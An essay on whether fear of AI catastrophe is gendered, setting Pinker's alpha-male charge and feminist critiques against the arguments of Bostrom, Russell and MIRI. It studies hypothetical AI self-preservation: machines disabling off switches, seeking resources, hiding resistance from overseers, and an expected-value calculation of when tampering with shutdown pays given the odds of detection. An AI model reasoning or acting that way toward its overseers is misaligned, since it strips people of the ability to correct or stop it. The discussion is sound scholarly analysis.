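# Is the fear of AI catastrophe gendered? Steven Pinker's alpha-male charge, feminist readings and the replies

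## The argument for AI existential risk, and four ways it could be called gendered

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual argument that this risk is real concerns superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. Since 2014 the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has held that people who tell stories of AI takeover mistake the psychology of dominant males for the nature of intelligence. Feminist writers, starting from different premises, have read the same stories as male or elite ideas about domination and control. People who defend the argument reply that it does not rely on any such psychology. Judging the dispute requires some knowledge of the argument itself and of earlier feminist work on science.

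### The risk argument by 2014

Alan Turing raised the worry in a 1951 radio address, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it again in 1960. The version people now debate took shape between 2008 and 2014.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it acts to prevent shutdown. It tries to get more computing power and energy because they help with chess, even at others' expense. It also protects its goal from change, because a later version with a different goal would play less chess. Omohundro said these tendencies, which he called "basic AI drives", would arise whatever a system's goal and however it was built.

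The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and both reappear in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Under that definition, a system could reason superbly and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a beach. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), an essay on Bostrom's book, draws attention to the words "could be" because the thesis is about what is possible. The claim that someone could build a machine with fixed and overriding final goals is weaker than the claim that someone will.

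Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. Bostrom lists five:

- continued existence;
- final goals that stay as they are;
- better reasoning and information;
- better technology;
- more resources.

He limited the claim to agents whose goals reach some way into the future, and added that an agent may have little reason to expand if it faces equally powerful rivals or lacks easy ways of using more resources. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel. He noted that most adults file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

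Bostrom opens his paper by warning against anthropomorphism, which is attributing human motives or feelings to something that may not have them. He takes his example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would share a human male's tastes. Pinker accused the AI risk literature of projecting male psychology onto machines, but that literature already contained this joke about people doing the same with aliens.

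The two theses do not predict a catastrophe by themselves. The argument also needs three premises:

- someone builds a system capable enough to get round the people who try to correct it;
- the system pursues goals in the world, choosing actions for their expected results;
- its goals differ from what people want, in some way that matters.

The third premise is that alignment fails, meaning that an AI system does not pursue what people intend or value. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, compare the difficulty of alignment to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat. In their reconstruction of the argument, the first premise follows from rapid self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a better one. If all three premises hold, instrumental convergence brings the system into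 conflict with people, because they control resources it could use and can switch it off.

Philosophers have criticized this argument on grounds unrelated to gender. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that it conflates two notions of intelligence. The prediction that machines will surpass us requires general intelligence, they say, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower, instrumental kind. Bostrom had already partly answered this objection by arguing that a system could fall short of full rationality and still be very powerful. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the convergence thesis depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, which its defenders still need to provide.

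### The coffee calculation

The best-known illustration of the self-preservation step comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set it out in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off.

Suppose the machine scores 1 for fetching the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Disabling the switch takes time and effort, which lowers its score by 0.01.

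- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

A machine that picks the action with the higher expected value will disable its off switch whenever the chance of being interrupted, multiplied by the value of its goal, is greater than the value it loses by disabling the switch. If the goal is worth 1 and disabling the switch loses 0.01, any chance above 1% is enough. The result is the same whether the goal is making tea or calculating digits of pi. The calculation includes no rank, rivalry, fear of death or wish to dominate.

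But the calculation assumes that the machine is certain about its objective, and that being switched off matters to it only because that would stop it from getting the coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what happens without that certainty. The robot in the paper aims at whatever is good for the human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait.

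Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth 1 to the human and a 20% chance to it being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Waiting for a human who will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad has an expected value of 0.8, because the human prevents the loss. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

That result depends on the human choosing well. With these numbers, if the human chooses wrongly more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where nobody would want the car to offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to imperfectly rational people and proves that uncertainty is then necessary for the robot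 to leave its switch alone.

On this account, the danger comes from designing a machine to treat a fixed objective as certain. A machine designed this way would be dangerous even if it had no aggressive temperament.

### Feminist studies of science and AI before 2014

Feminist epistemology is the study of how gender and social position affect what counts as knowledge and who counts as a knower.

The first is Evelyn Fox Keller, who trained as a physicist and turned to the history of science. Keller (1982), in *Feminism and Science*, observed that critics who accused science of male bias were making very different charges. The mildest was about jobs, since almost all scientists were men. Another was about the choice of problems; contraception research, for example, had concentrated on methods for women. A stronger charge was about how experiments were designed and interpreted, as in studies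 of learning that used only male rats. Keller thought that fair-minded scientists could accept all these criticisms without changing their idea of what science is.

Keller's own contribution was to the most radical charge, which concerned scientific ideology itself. She pointed to the rhetoric of early modern science, above all to Francis Bacon, who promised to deliver nature and her children and "make her your slave". She argued that control and domination are not essential to knowledge, and that where they appear among the goals of science, people have projected their own motives onto it. In her psychoanalytic explanation, boys come to associate being male with being separate because mothers do most of the early care and the culture defines masculinity as whatever is not feminine, and some boys defend that separateness by mastering others.

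The historian Ann Hibner Koblitz replied in *A historian looks at gender and science* (first published in 1987) that the view of science as inherently masculine rests on weak evidence and does nothing to help women. Her objection is strongest against the psychoanalytic part of the argument, which is hard to test, and weaker against Keller's more careful statements. Keller rejected the idea that objectivity belongs to men, and she found the same "conversation" with nature in the biologist George Wald as in the geneticist Barbara McClintock. In *Evelyn Fox Keller*, a television interview with the journalist Bill Moyers, she called empathy a human talent that people have labelled feminine. Her position is therefore not essentialism, the view that women and men have fixed natures that determine their behaviour. In the same interview she described *Frankenstein* as a story about men who create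 life without women and produce an agent of destruction. Later critics would say something similar about superintelligence.

Alison Adam brought these questions to computing in *Artificial Knowing* (1998), where she asked whose knowledge AI systems encode. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) describes her two main cases, Cyc and Soar, in detail. Cyc, begun in 1984, was an attempt to give a machine common sense by entering an enormous number of facts by hand. One entry was that an American driver is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The builders classed this as knowledge rather than belief. Adam objected that the driver's gender, age and race also affect the odds, so the "fact" described the world as it looked to middle-class professional men. Soar, a problem-solving program, drew on studies of how people reason, but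 the people studied were young male students at a single American institute.

Cyc's method is now out of fashion, but Keyes and Creel argue that Adam's question applies equally to systems that learn from large collections of web text and images. It also applies to alignment, because if the aim is a machine that does what people value, someone has to decide whose values count. Russell conceded in his 2016 article that people's values differ and conflict.

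### Four meanings of "gendered"

Keller's observation about the critics of science holds for the critics of the risk argument too. A person who calls the argument gendered may be making any of four claims:

- the hidden-premise claim: the argument works only with an unstated assumption taken from male psychology;
- the imagery claim: its pictures and vocabulary are about mastery and servitude;
- the authorship claim: its authors are mostly men, whose fears reflect their own position;
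- the distraction claim: it draws attention away from harms that fall more heavily on women.

Pinker's charge is of the hidden-premise kind. The scholar Kate Crawford and other feminist writers have mostly made the remaining three since 2016.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. The imagery claim is easy to document. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell approvingly quotes a radio address in which Turing imagines people keeping the machines "in a subservient position". Omohundro compared his chess robot to a human sociopath. But Turing and Omohundro could have made the same points in the terms we use for thermostats. The distraction claim needs evidence about where money and attention go. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version without the gender element and find no evidence that talk of existential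 risk caused the recent rise in AI investment; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. The gendered version also needs evidence that the neglected harms fall mainly on women.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the gender, class or politics of the person making an argument does not affect whether it is sound.

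Klement allows some exceptions. The origin of a belief counts in its favour if the process behind it is reliable, as eyesight is in good light. It is harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is probably false, because the critic has to show that the process produces more errors than truths. A toy that answers yes or no at random is unreliable, but it is right half the time, so learning that someone consulted it shows only that the belief lacks support. Proof that fear of AI grew out of male anxiety would therefore leave open whether AI is dangerous.

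It would still be worth knowing whether the fear of AI catastrophe has a gendered origin. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a belief's origins are irrelevant only when there is strong independent evidence. For example, German scientists under the Nazis helped to establish that smoking causes cancer, and the finding stands because anyone can check it. Where such evidence is missing, he argues, a belief's history is a fair guide to its credibility. Yudkowsky accepts something similar in *The Genetic Fallacy*, with the example that people trust a chess computer's move because they know what sort of process produced it.

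Anyone can check some parts of the risk argument, such as the coffee sum, so the origin of those parts is irrelevant. Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, or how soon it might happen, rest partly on judgement, so a reader may reasonably ask who is judging and what they have to lose. The authorship claim has a legitimate use here. It applies to sceptics as well, and Russell has used the same kind of reasoning against them, attributing some AI researchers' denials to "tribalism". The imagery claim bears mostly on remedies, because people who picture AI as a rebellious servant may choose tighter restraints when a different objective would work better. The distraction claim is about priorities. It could be entirely correct even if the risk is real, and both problems would then need attention.

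Only the hidden-premise claim bears directly on whether the argument is sound. If some step holds only for creatures with the psychology of dominant males, the argument fails for machines without that psychology. Anyone who makes this claim has to identify the step. It would have to be among the premises behind the coffee calculation, in particular the assumption that people will build machines that pursue a fixed goal with no regard for anything else, because the calculation itself contains no such step.

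## Pinker's alpha-male charge and the first replies, 2014 to 2023

In November 2014 the online magazine Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and asked other writers to comment on it. Lanier (2014) compared the fear of a machine takeover to religious belief and argued that it distracts people from practical problems. Pinker first made his charge in one of the comments, where he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

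He repeated the phrase in his answer to Edge's 2015 annual question, on machines that think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection, which had shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He also found it telling that few "techno-prophets" considered whether AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but not wanting to kill innocent people or dominate civilization. Shermer (2017) relayed both remarks to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

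Pinker did not always use the gendered wording. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science published in 2018, makes the same argument without mentioning alpha males or women. There he blamed a "Nietzschean will to power". He used that phrase again in 2019 in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where the alpha male appears only in the editor's introduction. The term "alpha male" reappeared in a written debate in 2022.

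### The argument in steps

With or without the alpha male, the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. People want to dominate rivals and gather resources because natural selection, a competitive process, built those wants into human brains.
3. Engineers design AI systems, which never had to compete for food or mates.
4. An AI system therefore need not want to dominate anyone, however intelligent it is.

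Pinker credits the first step to the philosopher David Hume. In Popular Science, Pinker illustrated the conclusion with the shmoos, creatures in an old comic strip who use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. A shmoo can without contradiction be clever and have no wish to rule.

The remark about women has the same purpose. One kind of intelligent creature without an urge to dominate is enough to show that intelligence doesn't always come with that urge. But women are a worse example than shmoos, because the claim generalizes about half of humanity, and Pinker offered no evidence for it in 2015. It also complicates his second step, because natural selection produced women's brains too, so if women lack the urge, evolution alone does not explain the urge.

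Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador ran into the same difficulty in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They added that among Asian elephants, which are also intelligent, females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

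These examples support the first step, since nobody thinks male elephants fight because they are cleverer than females. But they are weak evidence about testosterone, because male and female elephants also differ in size, social life and what they stand to gain from a fight, and comparing the sexes cannot separate the hormone's effect from the effects of those differences. If anything, the examples suggest that males fight because they are competing for something. That matters for AI because a machine without hormones could still compete with people for something it needs.

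The third step has also become less secure. Engineers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it by and about people who want power, so a model could acquire that motive without anyone designing it. This is compatible with Pinker's claim, which was only that AI need not have such motives, but his argument can't establish that a particular system lacks them.

### Domination as a means

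The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky helped to found, replied within weeks. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* quotes Pinker's comment and welcomes part of it. MIRI said he had accepted the orthogonality thesis by separating intelligence from goals, and agreed that expecting a machine to behave like a despot would be anthropomorphism.

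Its concern was instead instrumental convergence, which gives even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi a reason to turn every available resource into computers, and to get rid of people who might interfere or build a rival. This does not contradict Pinker's four steps, because a machine that does not seek dominance for its own sake could still take control as a means to something else.

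Russell replied similarly in the same Edge conversation. He conceded that many arguments about AI risk had been unconvincing, including some about evil intent appearing spontaneously, but complained that several contributors were answering those and ignoring the better ones. In his 2019 article, he quoted Pinker's alpha-male sentence. He wrote that it makes no difference whether engineers build in a desire for self-preservation or resources, because the machine will acquire these as subgoals of whatever objective it has, "regardless of its gender".

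This is a good answer to the charge that the argument contains a hidden premise about male psychology. It is weaker as a prediction, because MIRI claimed that taking over the world is a good idea for "almost any" goal, leaving out Bostrom's exceptions, such as an agent that faces powerful rivals.

In the coffee calculation, the machine had a 10% chance of being switched off, so leaving the switch alone was worth 0.9. Suppose instead that an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability *p*, and that people shut the machine down for good if they catch it trying. The attempt is then worth *p*, so the machine does better by tampering only if *p* is above 0.9. If its estimated chance of being caught is one in five, it will leave the switch alone, even though its goal gives no weight to the people who control it.

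The subgoal argument works only if a machine can reliably achieve its goals, and Pinker doubted that any machine could. In Popular Science he quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent program that designs a better chip and then has to manufacture it, which takes factories, energy and materials from all over the world. Without people's cooperation, Pinker wrote, such a system would remain a brain in a vat. This objection is about power, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the people writing about AI are men.

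### The iPhone and the bee

Pinker called the subgoal argument fallacious when he debated Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), and he gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet. A honeybee that stings someone dies, because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself.

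Neither example works well. An iPhone does not choose actions for their expected results, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The bee dies because its survival doesn't serve the colony at that moment. Russell could easily accept this, since he claims that a machine will protect itself when, and because, doing so helps it achieve its goal. The bee does refute the cruder claim that an intelligent system must always preserve itself.

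Pinker argued more convincingly that although engineers could make a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down, nobody would buy it. Companies do have a reason to get rid of behaviour that annoys or frightens people. But that incentive works only on behaviour people notice, and a machine with a reason to resist being switched off may also have a reason to hide that resistance.

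Pinker also objected to Russell's comparisons with humans outcompeting chimpanzees and American generals outthinking Iraqi ones, saying that both assume the cleverer side is already in competition with the other. He had a point, because the chimpanzee comparison shows what a more intelligent species can do to a less intelligent one but doesn't explain why a machine would do it. That reason has to come from the argument about subgoals, which Russell turned to in his answer. He denied that anyone was imagining machines as alpha males, and said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed that a will to dominate was the problem.

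### Would such a machine be stupid?

Pinker's second argument does not depend on evolution or gender. It targets stories in which a machine does terrible damage by taking an instruction too literally, such as flooding a town when asked to maintain the water level behind a dam, or turning people into paper clips when asked to make paper clips. In 2018 he called these stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what a simple request means. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting goals and understand what a speaker intends.

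This is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, an intelligent machine can pursue a bad goal even if it understands what its designers meant. Russell argued in 2019, against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that a machine may know its plan causes problems for people but have no reason to avoid them if nobody included them in its objective. To rule this out, Pinker has to assume that engineers will build machines that aim to do what people mean. That is a reasonable hope, but intelligence does not guarantee it.

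Émile P. Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, attacked the 2018 chapter at length and summarized the attack in Salon. Torres objected that Pinker had quoted several people in ways that misrepresented their views, and had listed Russell among the experts who were not worried about AI. Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He said that he had used the quotations as apt sayings, not as evidence of their authors' positions, and that the article in question about Russell gave reasons for optimism.

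Pinker then accused Russell of a "two-step" that he thought common among people who spread fear of AI. They imagine a powerful technology without obvious safeguards, then announce that it needs them. He wrote that nobody would build a machine with one goal and no regard for anything else, when even his food processor has a safety guard.

Torres was right about Russell, whose 2019 article describes the likely result of the current approach to AI as possibly catastrophic. Pinker's remark that his book was an "existential threat" to Torres's career is an example of the genetic fallacy. The two-step is a more serious objection. If everyone agrees that safeguards are necessary and engineers always add them, the warnings are redundant. Russell has to reply that nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard, and much of the 2020 debate was about whether that is true.

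### One goal or many

In that debate Pinker repeatedly pointed out that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal. Even a car, he said, has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the number of goals a red herring because, however many a machine has, they add up to a single ranking of possible futures. What matters is whether that ranking leaves out something people care about.

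Suppose, for example, that a machine divides 100 units of water among farms, a town and a river, and its designers forget about the river.

| What the designers included | Score the machine maximizes | Farms | Town | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | √farms | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Farms and town | √farms + √town | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All three | √farms + √town + √river | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

In the second row, the machine finds a sensible balance between conflicting goals, as Pinker says an intelligent system would. It still leaves the river no water, because leaving it 10 units would cut the score from 14.1 to 13.4. Russell's own example was the colour of the sky. Nobody would list it among human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

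Pinker did not dispute the logic, but he objected that it applies to a machine with a general goal and the power to pursue it by any means, whereas engineers build tools for specific problems. He thought testing would reveal the omission. The river would run low in a trial, someone would complain, and the designers would add a term.

### Trust in testing

Pinker's confidence in testing goes back to 2015, when he wrote that AI would need only the common sense that already goes into table saws and space heaters, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". By 2019 he had added that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the designs.

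The safety record is impressive, but it began with accidents. Learning from accidents works when a society can survive the first failures and correct their causes, and whether this holds for AI is in dispute. Russell added that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could go wrong, so citing that culture as a reason for them to stop makes little sense.

Russell also doubted that testing could do what Pinker asked of it. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error. Testing a powerful AI system would be much harder, because testers would have to foresee every way it could use the world to reach its objective. Russell's other example was an online exchange with LeCun, who had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about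 click-through, the practice of showing people what they are likely to click on. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years earlier and, when Russell asked why, said that it had been the wrong objective.

The story supports both men. A company full of experts gave a system the wrong objective and released it to a huge number of people. The company then noticed the mistake and changed the system, as Pinker would expect. But the system did not resist the change, and Russell worries about systems that would.

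His remedy was to build machines that treat what people want as uncertain, like the robot in the off-switch game. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person who knows which. For such a machine, the expected value of acting at once is 0, and the expected value of asking first is 5. A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking, because it would treat any objection as a mistake. The two machines can be equally intelligent, and neither has power as a goal. They behave differently because their designers specified the objective differently.

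This result qualifies both MIRI's reply and Pinker's reassurance. MIRI had allowed that a machine might let someone change its goals if it trusted them to make good changes, but thought a superhuman machine would never trust people that way. In the off-switch game, the machine does trust people, at least to know what they want. Pinker is right, then, that intelligence does not inevitably bring dangerous motives, but engineers had not been using the safe design. Russell admitted that he was partly to blame because he had taught the fixed-objective approach in three editions of his textbook. He said his alternative had unsolved problems too. For example, a machine might learn to change what people want to make them easier to satisfy.

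Russell and Pinker disagreed less about what would happen than about the argument. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligence would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and a strong response to them. Pinker accepted that designers should anticipate reasonable risks, but thought that talk of extinction drew talent away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

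### Aaronson, Hanania and the meaning of intelligence

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up the argument in June 2022, shortly before he began a year of safety work at the AI company OpenAI. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), Pinker warned against imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson replied that a machine would not need that lust, only a view of how the world should be that differed from most people's and the power to act on it. He wrote that humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, in most cases without wishing to dominate them, because the animals were in the way or people did not care enough to protect them.

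That is a better comparison than Russell's chimpanzees, because it makes the lack of a motive explicit. It also shows a disagreement that has nothing to do with psychology. Pinker assumed that nobody would give a machine an open-ended goal such as curing cancer and wide freedom to pursue it, while Aaronson thought that over a long enough future at least one organization would.

Most of their exchange was about whether "superintelligence" means anything. Pinker held that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so it makes no sense to imagine a machine with much more intelligence than people have. Aaronson proposed the test case of a simulated Albert Einstein that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker answered that Einstein had been no genius about politics, and that a faster Einstein would still have to wait for the results of experiments. A month later,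 in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and recognize but no real creature will ever have. Aaronson asked why the human brain should be anywhere near the physical limit, when the width of the birth canal and limited energy had restricted its size.

Aaronson had the stronger case here. Pinker's point about experiments is a reason to expect slower progress, and his point about Einstein's politics shows that ability in one field may not carry over to another. Neither point rules out a machine that is better than people at most things that matter. His observations about the AI systems of the time also became outdated quickly. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, and in 2022 he wrote that people used the language model GPT-3 for articles and legal briefs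 only to show that it could imitate such writing. Lawyers and journalists now use its successors in their daily work.

In 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published a further exchange of emails with Pinker. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania suggested that arguments about IQ encourage people to imagine intelligence as a single scale that extends across species and to machines. Pinker again asked why an AI system would have the goal of killing everyone, and wrote that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would think it natural to build one that aims to maximize its own power. But MIRI and Russell had argued since 2014 that a machine could seek power to achieve some other goal, even one chosen by a careful and well-meaning engineer, and they had never supposed that an engineer would make power the goal.

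## Feminist readings of superintelligence stories since 2016

In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, published "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" in the New York Times. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced bias, she argued, had more immediate threats to worry about. Boing Boing, which quoted the passage, summed up those threats as discrimination by the software used in sentencing, policing, hiring and terrorist watchlists. In a Twitter post, Crawford described her subject as "race, gender and AI" and attributed the fear to billionaires.

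Crawford made the authorship claim and the distraction claim together. Unlike Pinker, she did not identify a faulty step in the argument for AI risk. Her "perhaps" introduces a guess about why certain men find the danger vivid. A rich man may well think about superintelligence because lesser threats, such as an algorithm refusing him a loan, do not reach him, but he may still be right about it.

### Servants and rebels

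Scholars have since looked more closely at the stories themselves. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at Cambridge, sorted stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Longer life | Losing one's humanity |
| Freedom from work | Becoming obsolete |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | Estrangement from other people |
| Power over others | An uprising by the machines |

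Rachel Adams, who studies AI and society, complained in Hero's interview *Coded Misogyny* that writing about these hopes and fears was "very flat from a gendered perspective". Her own reading of the scheme covers female automata in older fiction and then assistants such as Siri and Alexa. She argues that when people imagine a machine as a woman, they cannot easily separate hope from fear, because the same machine attracts and threatens them. Companies try to reconcile the two by giving assistants a traditionally feminine manner, so that a powerful technology seems content to serve.

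This claim is about imagery, and examples are easy to find. Cross, writing about robots in art, points out that the rebel leader in the 1927 film *Metropolis* has a woman's face. In *Ex Machina*, Ava charms the man who has come to test her and then escapes. Such characters complicate Pinker's remark that few "techno-prophets" imagine AI developing along female lines. He was not writing about film-makers, who had been imagining female machines, some of them dangerous, for decades.

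*Gender imaginaries in sci-fi and real-life AI* (2026) treats *The Stepford Wives*, the 1975 film about subservient robot wives, and its 2004 remake as films about women's confinement to domestic service and men's control of their bodies. The robots in the 1975 film do exactly what their owners want, and the victims are the women they replace. A person who worries only about machines escaping control would see no problem with these robots. The film therefore raises the question of whose wishes a machine should follow, which Alison Adam also asked about earlier AI systems.

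Cave, who has also written about the idea of intelligence, said in an interview on the podcast The Good Robot that developing AI justly means not worsening "the great historical injustices of patriarchy". He traces one of those injustices to an old Western belief that the more intelligent should rule the less intelligent, which philosophers and officials used to justify slavery, colonial rule and the exclusion of women from public life. He argues that men who have absorbed this belief will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to rule them, and that they have the most to lose if it does.

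Cave's history explains why many people assume that anything smarter than us would be our ruler. But the risk argument concerns what a machine could do, and a machine could take resources without any right to rule. His history does more to undermine the idea that intelligence is a single scale for ranking people, animals and machines. Pinker also rejected that scale, for different reasons.

*Feminist AI* (2023), a collection that Cave co-edited, includes a study that found only 9 women among the 116 scientists in a century of influential films about AI. We can learn a good deal from this count about who audiences expect to build such machines, but it isn't evidence of how the machines would behave.

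### Patriarchy's fear of itself

Kielos-Marçal (2024) made the boldest version of the argument in the New Statesman article *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence*, describing the fear of AI catastrophe as patriarchy's fear of itself. Her argument starts from projection, attributing to others what is in one's own mind. She wrote that when Elon Musk says he fears AI, he is really talking about himself. In her account, men like him assume that a superintelligent machine would behave as they would in its place, so they expect it to conquer everything around it.

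She then extended the diagnosis from individual men to a "patriarchal imagination" in which every relationship is one of domination and AI can only be a servant or a master. Nobody needs to regulate AI if it is a servant, while governments should ban or severely restrict it if it is a future master. Neither picture helps a government write rules for hiring software or surveillance cameras.

Kielos-Marçal's main example is Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paper clips and destroys civilization to make more of them. (She dates the story to 2014, but Bostrom had used it in 2003.) The example is awkward for her argument because the machine has no rival to beat and takes no pleasure in power, and people just happen to be in its way. She notes herself that the robots in our current nightmares are not motivated by desire or violence, and writes that "The machines don't really intend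 to kill us." But if the machine has no wish to conquer anyone, the men who fear it can't be projecting that wish onto it.

Her essay also contains a better version of the charge. She describes the paper-clip machine's logic as completely rational and completely insane, and she accuses powerful men of failing to think about the wider consequences of their actions. On this reading, they project their single-mindedness onto the machine and recognize in it their own habit of pursuing one measure of success, such as output or profit, and ignoring everyone this harms.

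That version fits the story much better, but it makes the danger more believable. Pinker thinks no sensible engineer would build a machine that pursues one goal with no regard for anything else. If Kielos-Marçal is right about the men who own the technology companies, they are the kind of people who might build one.

She also objects that people expect AI to resemble human intelligence, when dolphins, with their sonar, and mimosa plants, which can learn, show how varied intelligence is. Bostrom would agree, since the orthogonality thesis allows for minds much stranger than a dolphin's, but such a mind could still need the same electricity that people need.

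Her remarks about the past are less useful. She reports that archaeologists and anthropologists increasingly think women invented sharpened sticks for gathering food, before anyone adapted them for hunting. If so, technology did not begin with weapons. But we can infer little about a tool's later uses from its first.

A few months earlier, Pravina Rudra had offered a rather different diagnosis in the New Statesman (2023). She described effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as largely male and preoccupied with AI turning on its creators. She attributed this preoccupation partly to the argument that even a small chance of a catastrophe outweighs most other concerns if it would prevent the lives of all future generations. But she also saw a "superhero complex" in which shy, clever men imagine saving the world. Her example was a poem on Bostrom's website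 about colleagues who are tweedy dons by day and superheroes after dark.

Kielos-Marçal describes men who worry about AI as afraid of losing their power, while Rudra describes them as enjoying the prospect of becoming heroes. Both accounts fit the same public statements, and neither writer says what a man could say or do that would count against hers. A hostile critic could invent a third account, in which men dismiss the danger because they don't like to look frightened. Choosing among these explanations would require studying the people they describe and comparing them with similar people who aren't worried about AI.

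### Hormones or institutions

These writers agree with Pinker that people project domination onto machines, but they don't agree that domination comes from natural selection and testosterone. Many feminists reject that explanation as essentialist and look for the cause in upbringing, law, property and the organization of work, all of which people can change.

*Beyond the Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this approach to existential risk. It criticizes *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord surveys the ways humanity might destroy itself or lose its future. Ord calls for wiser governance and better cooperation, but the essay objects that he leaves the institutions behind the dangers largely unexamined. It argues that men built the institutions of war, science and technology around competition, hierarchy and control, and that Ord's list of risks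 reflects those values.

The objection fails for some of Ord's risks, because no institution produces asteroids or supervolcanoes, but it is much stronger for AI. Suppose two companies both know that another six months of testing would make their systems safer, but each fears that the other will release first. Both may cut the testing short, even though both would prefer that neither did. This problem doesn't depend on the sex of the people in charge, but an institution that rewards winning above everything else will face it more often. Atanasoski, in *Feminist Approaches to AI in the Age of the ‘New’ Cold War*, examines the same problem between states, where fear of annihilation and competition with rivals have encouraged people to describe advanced AI as a "New Manhattan Project".

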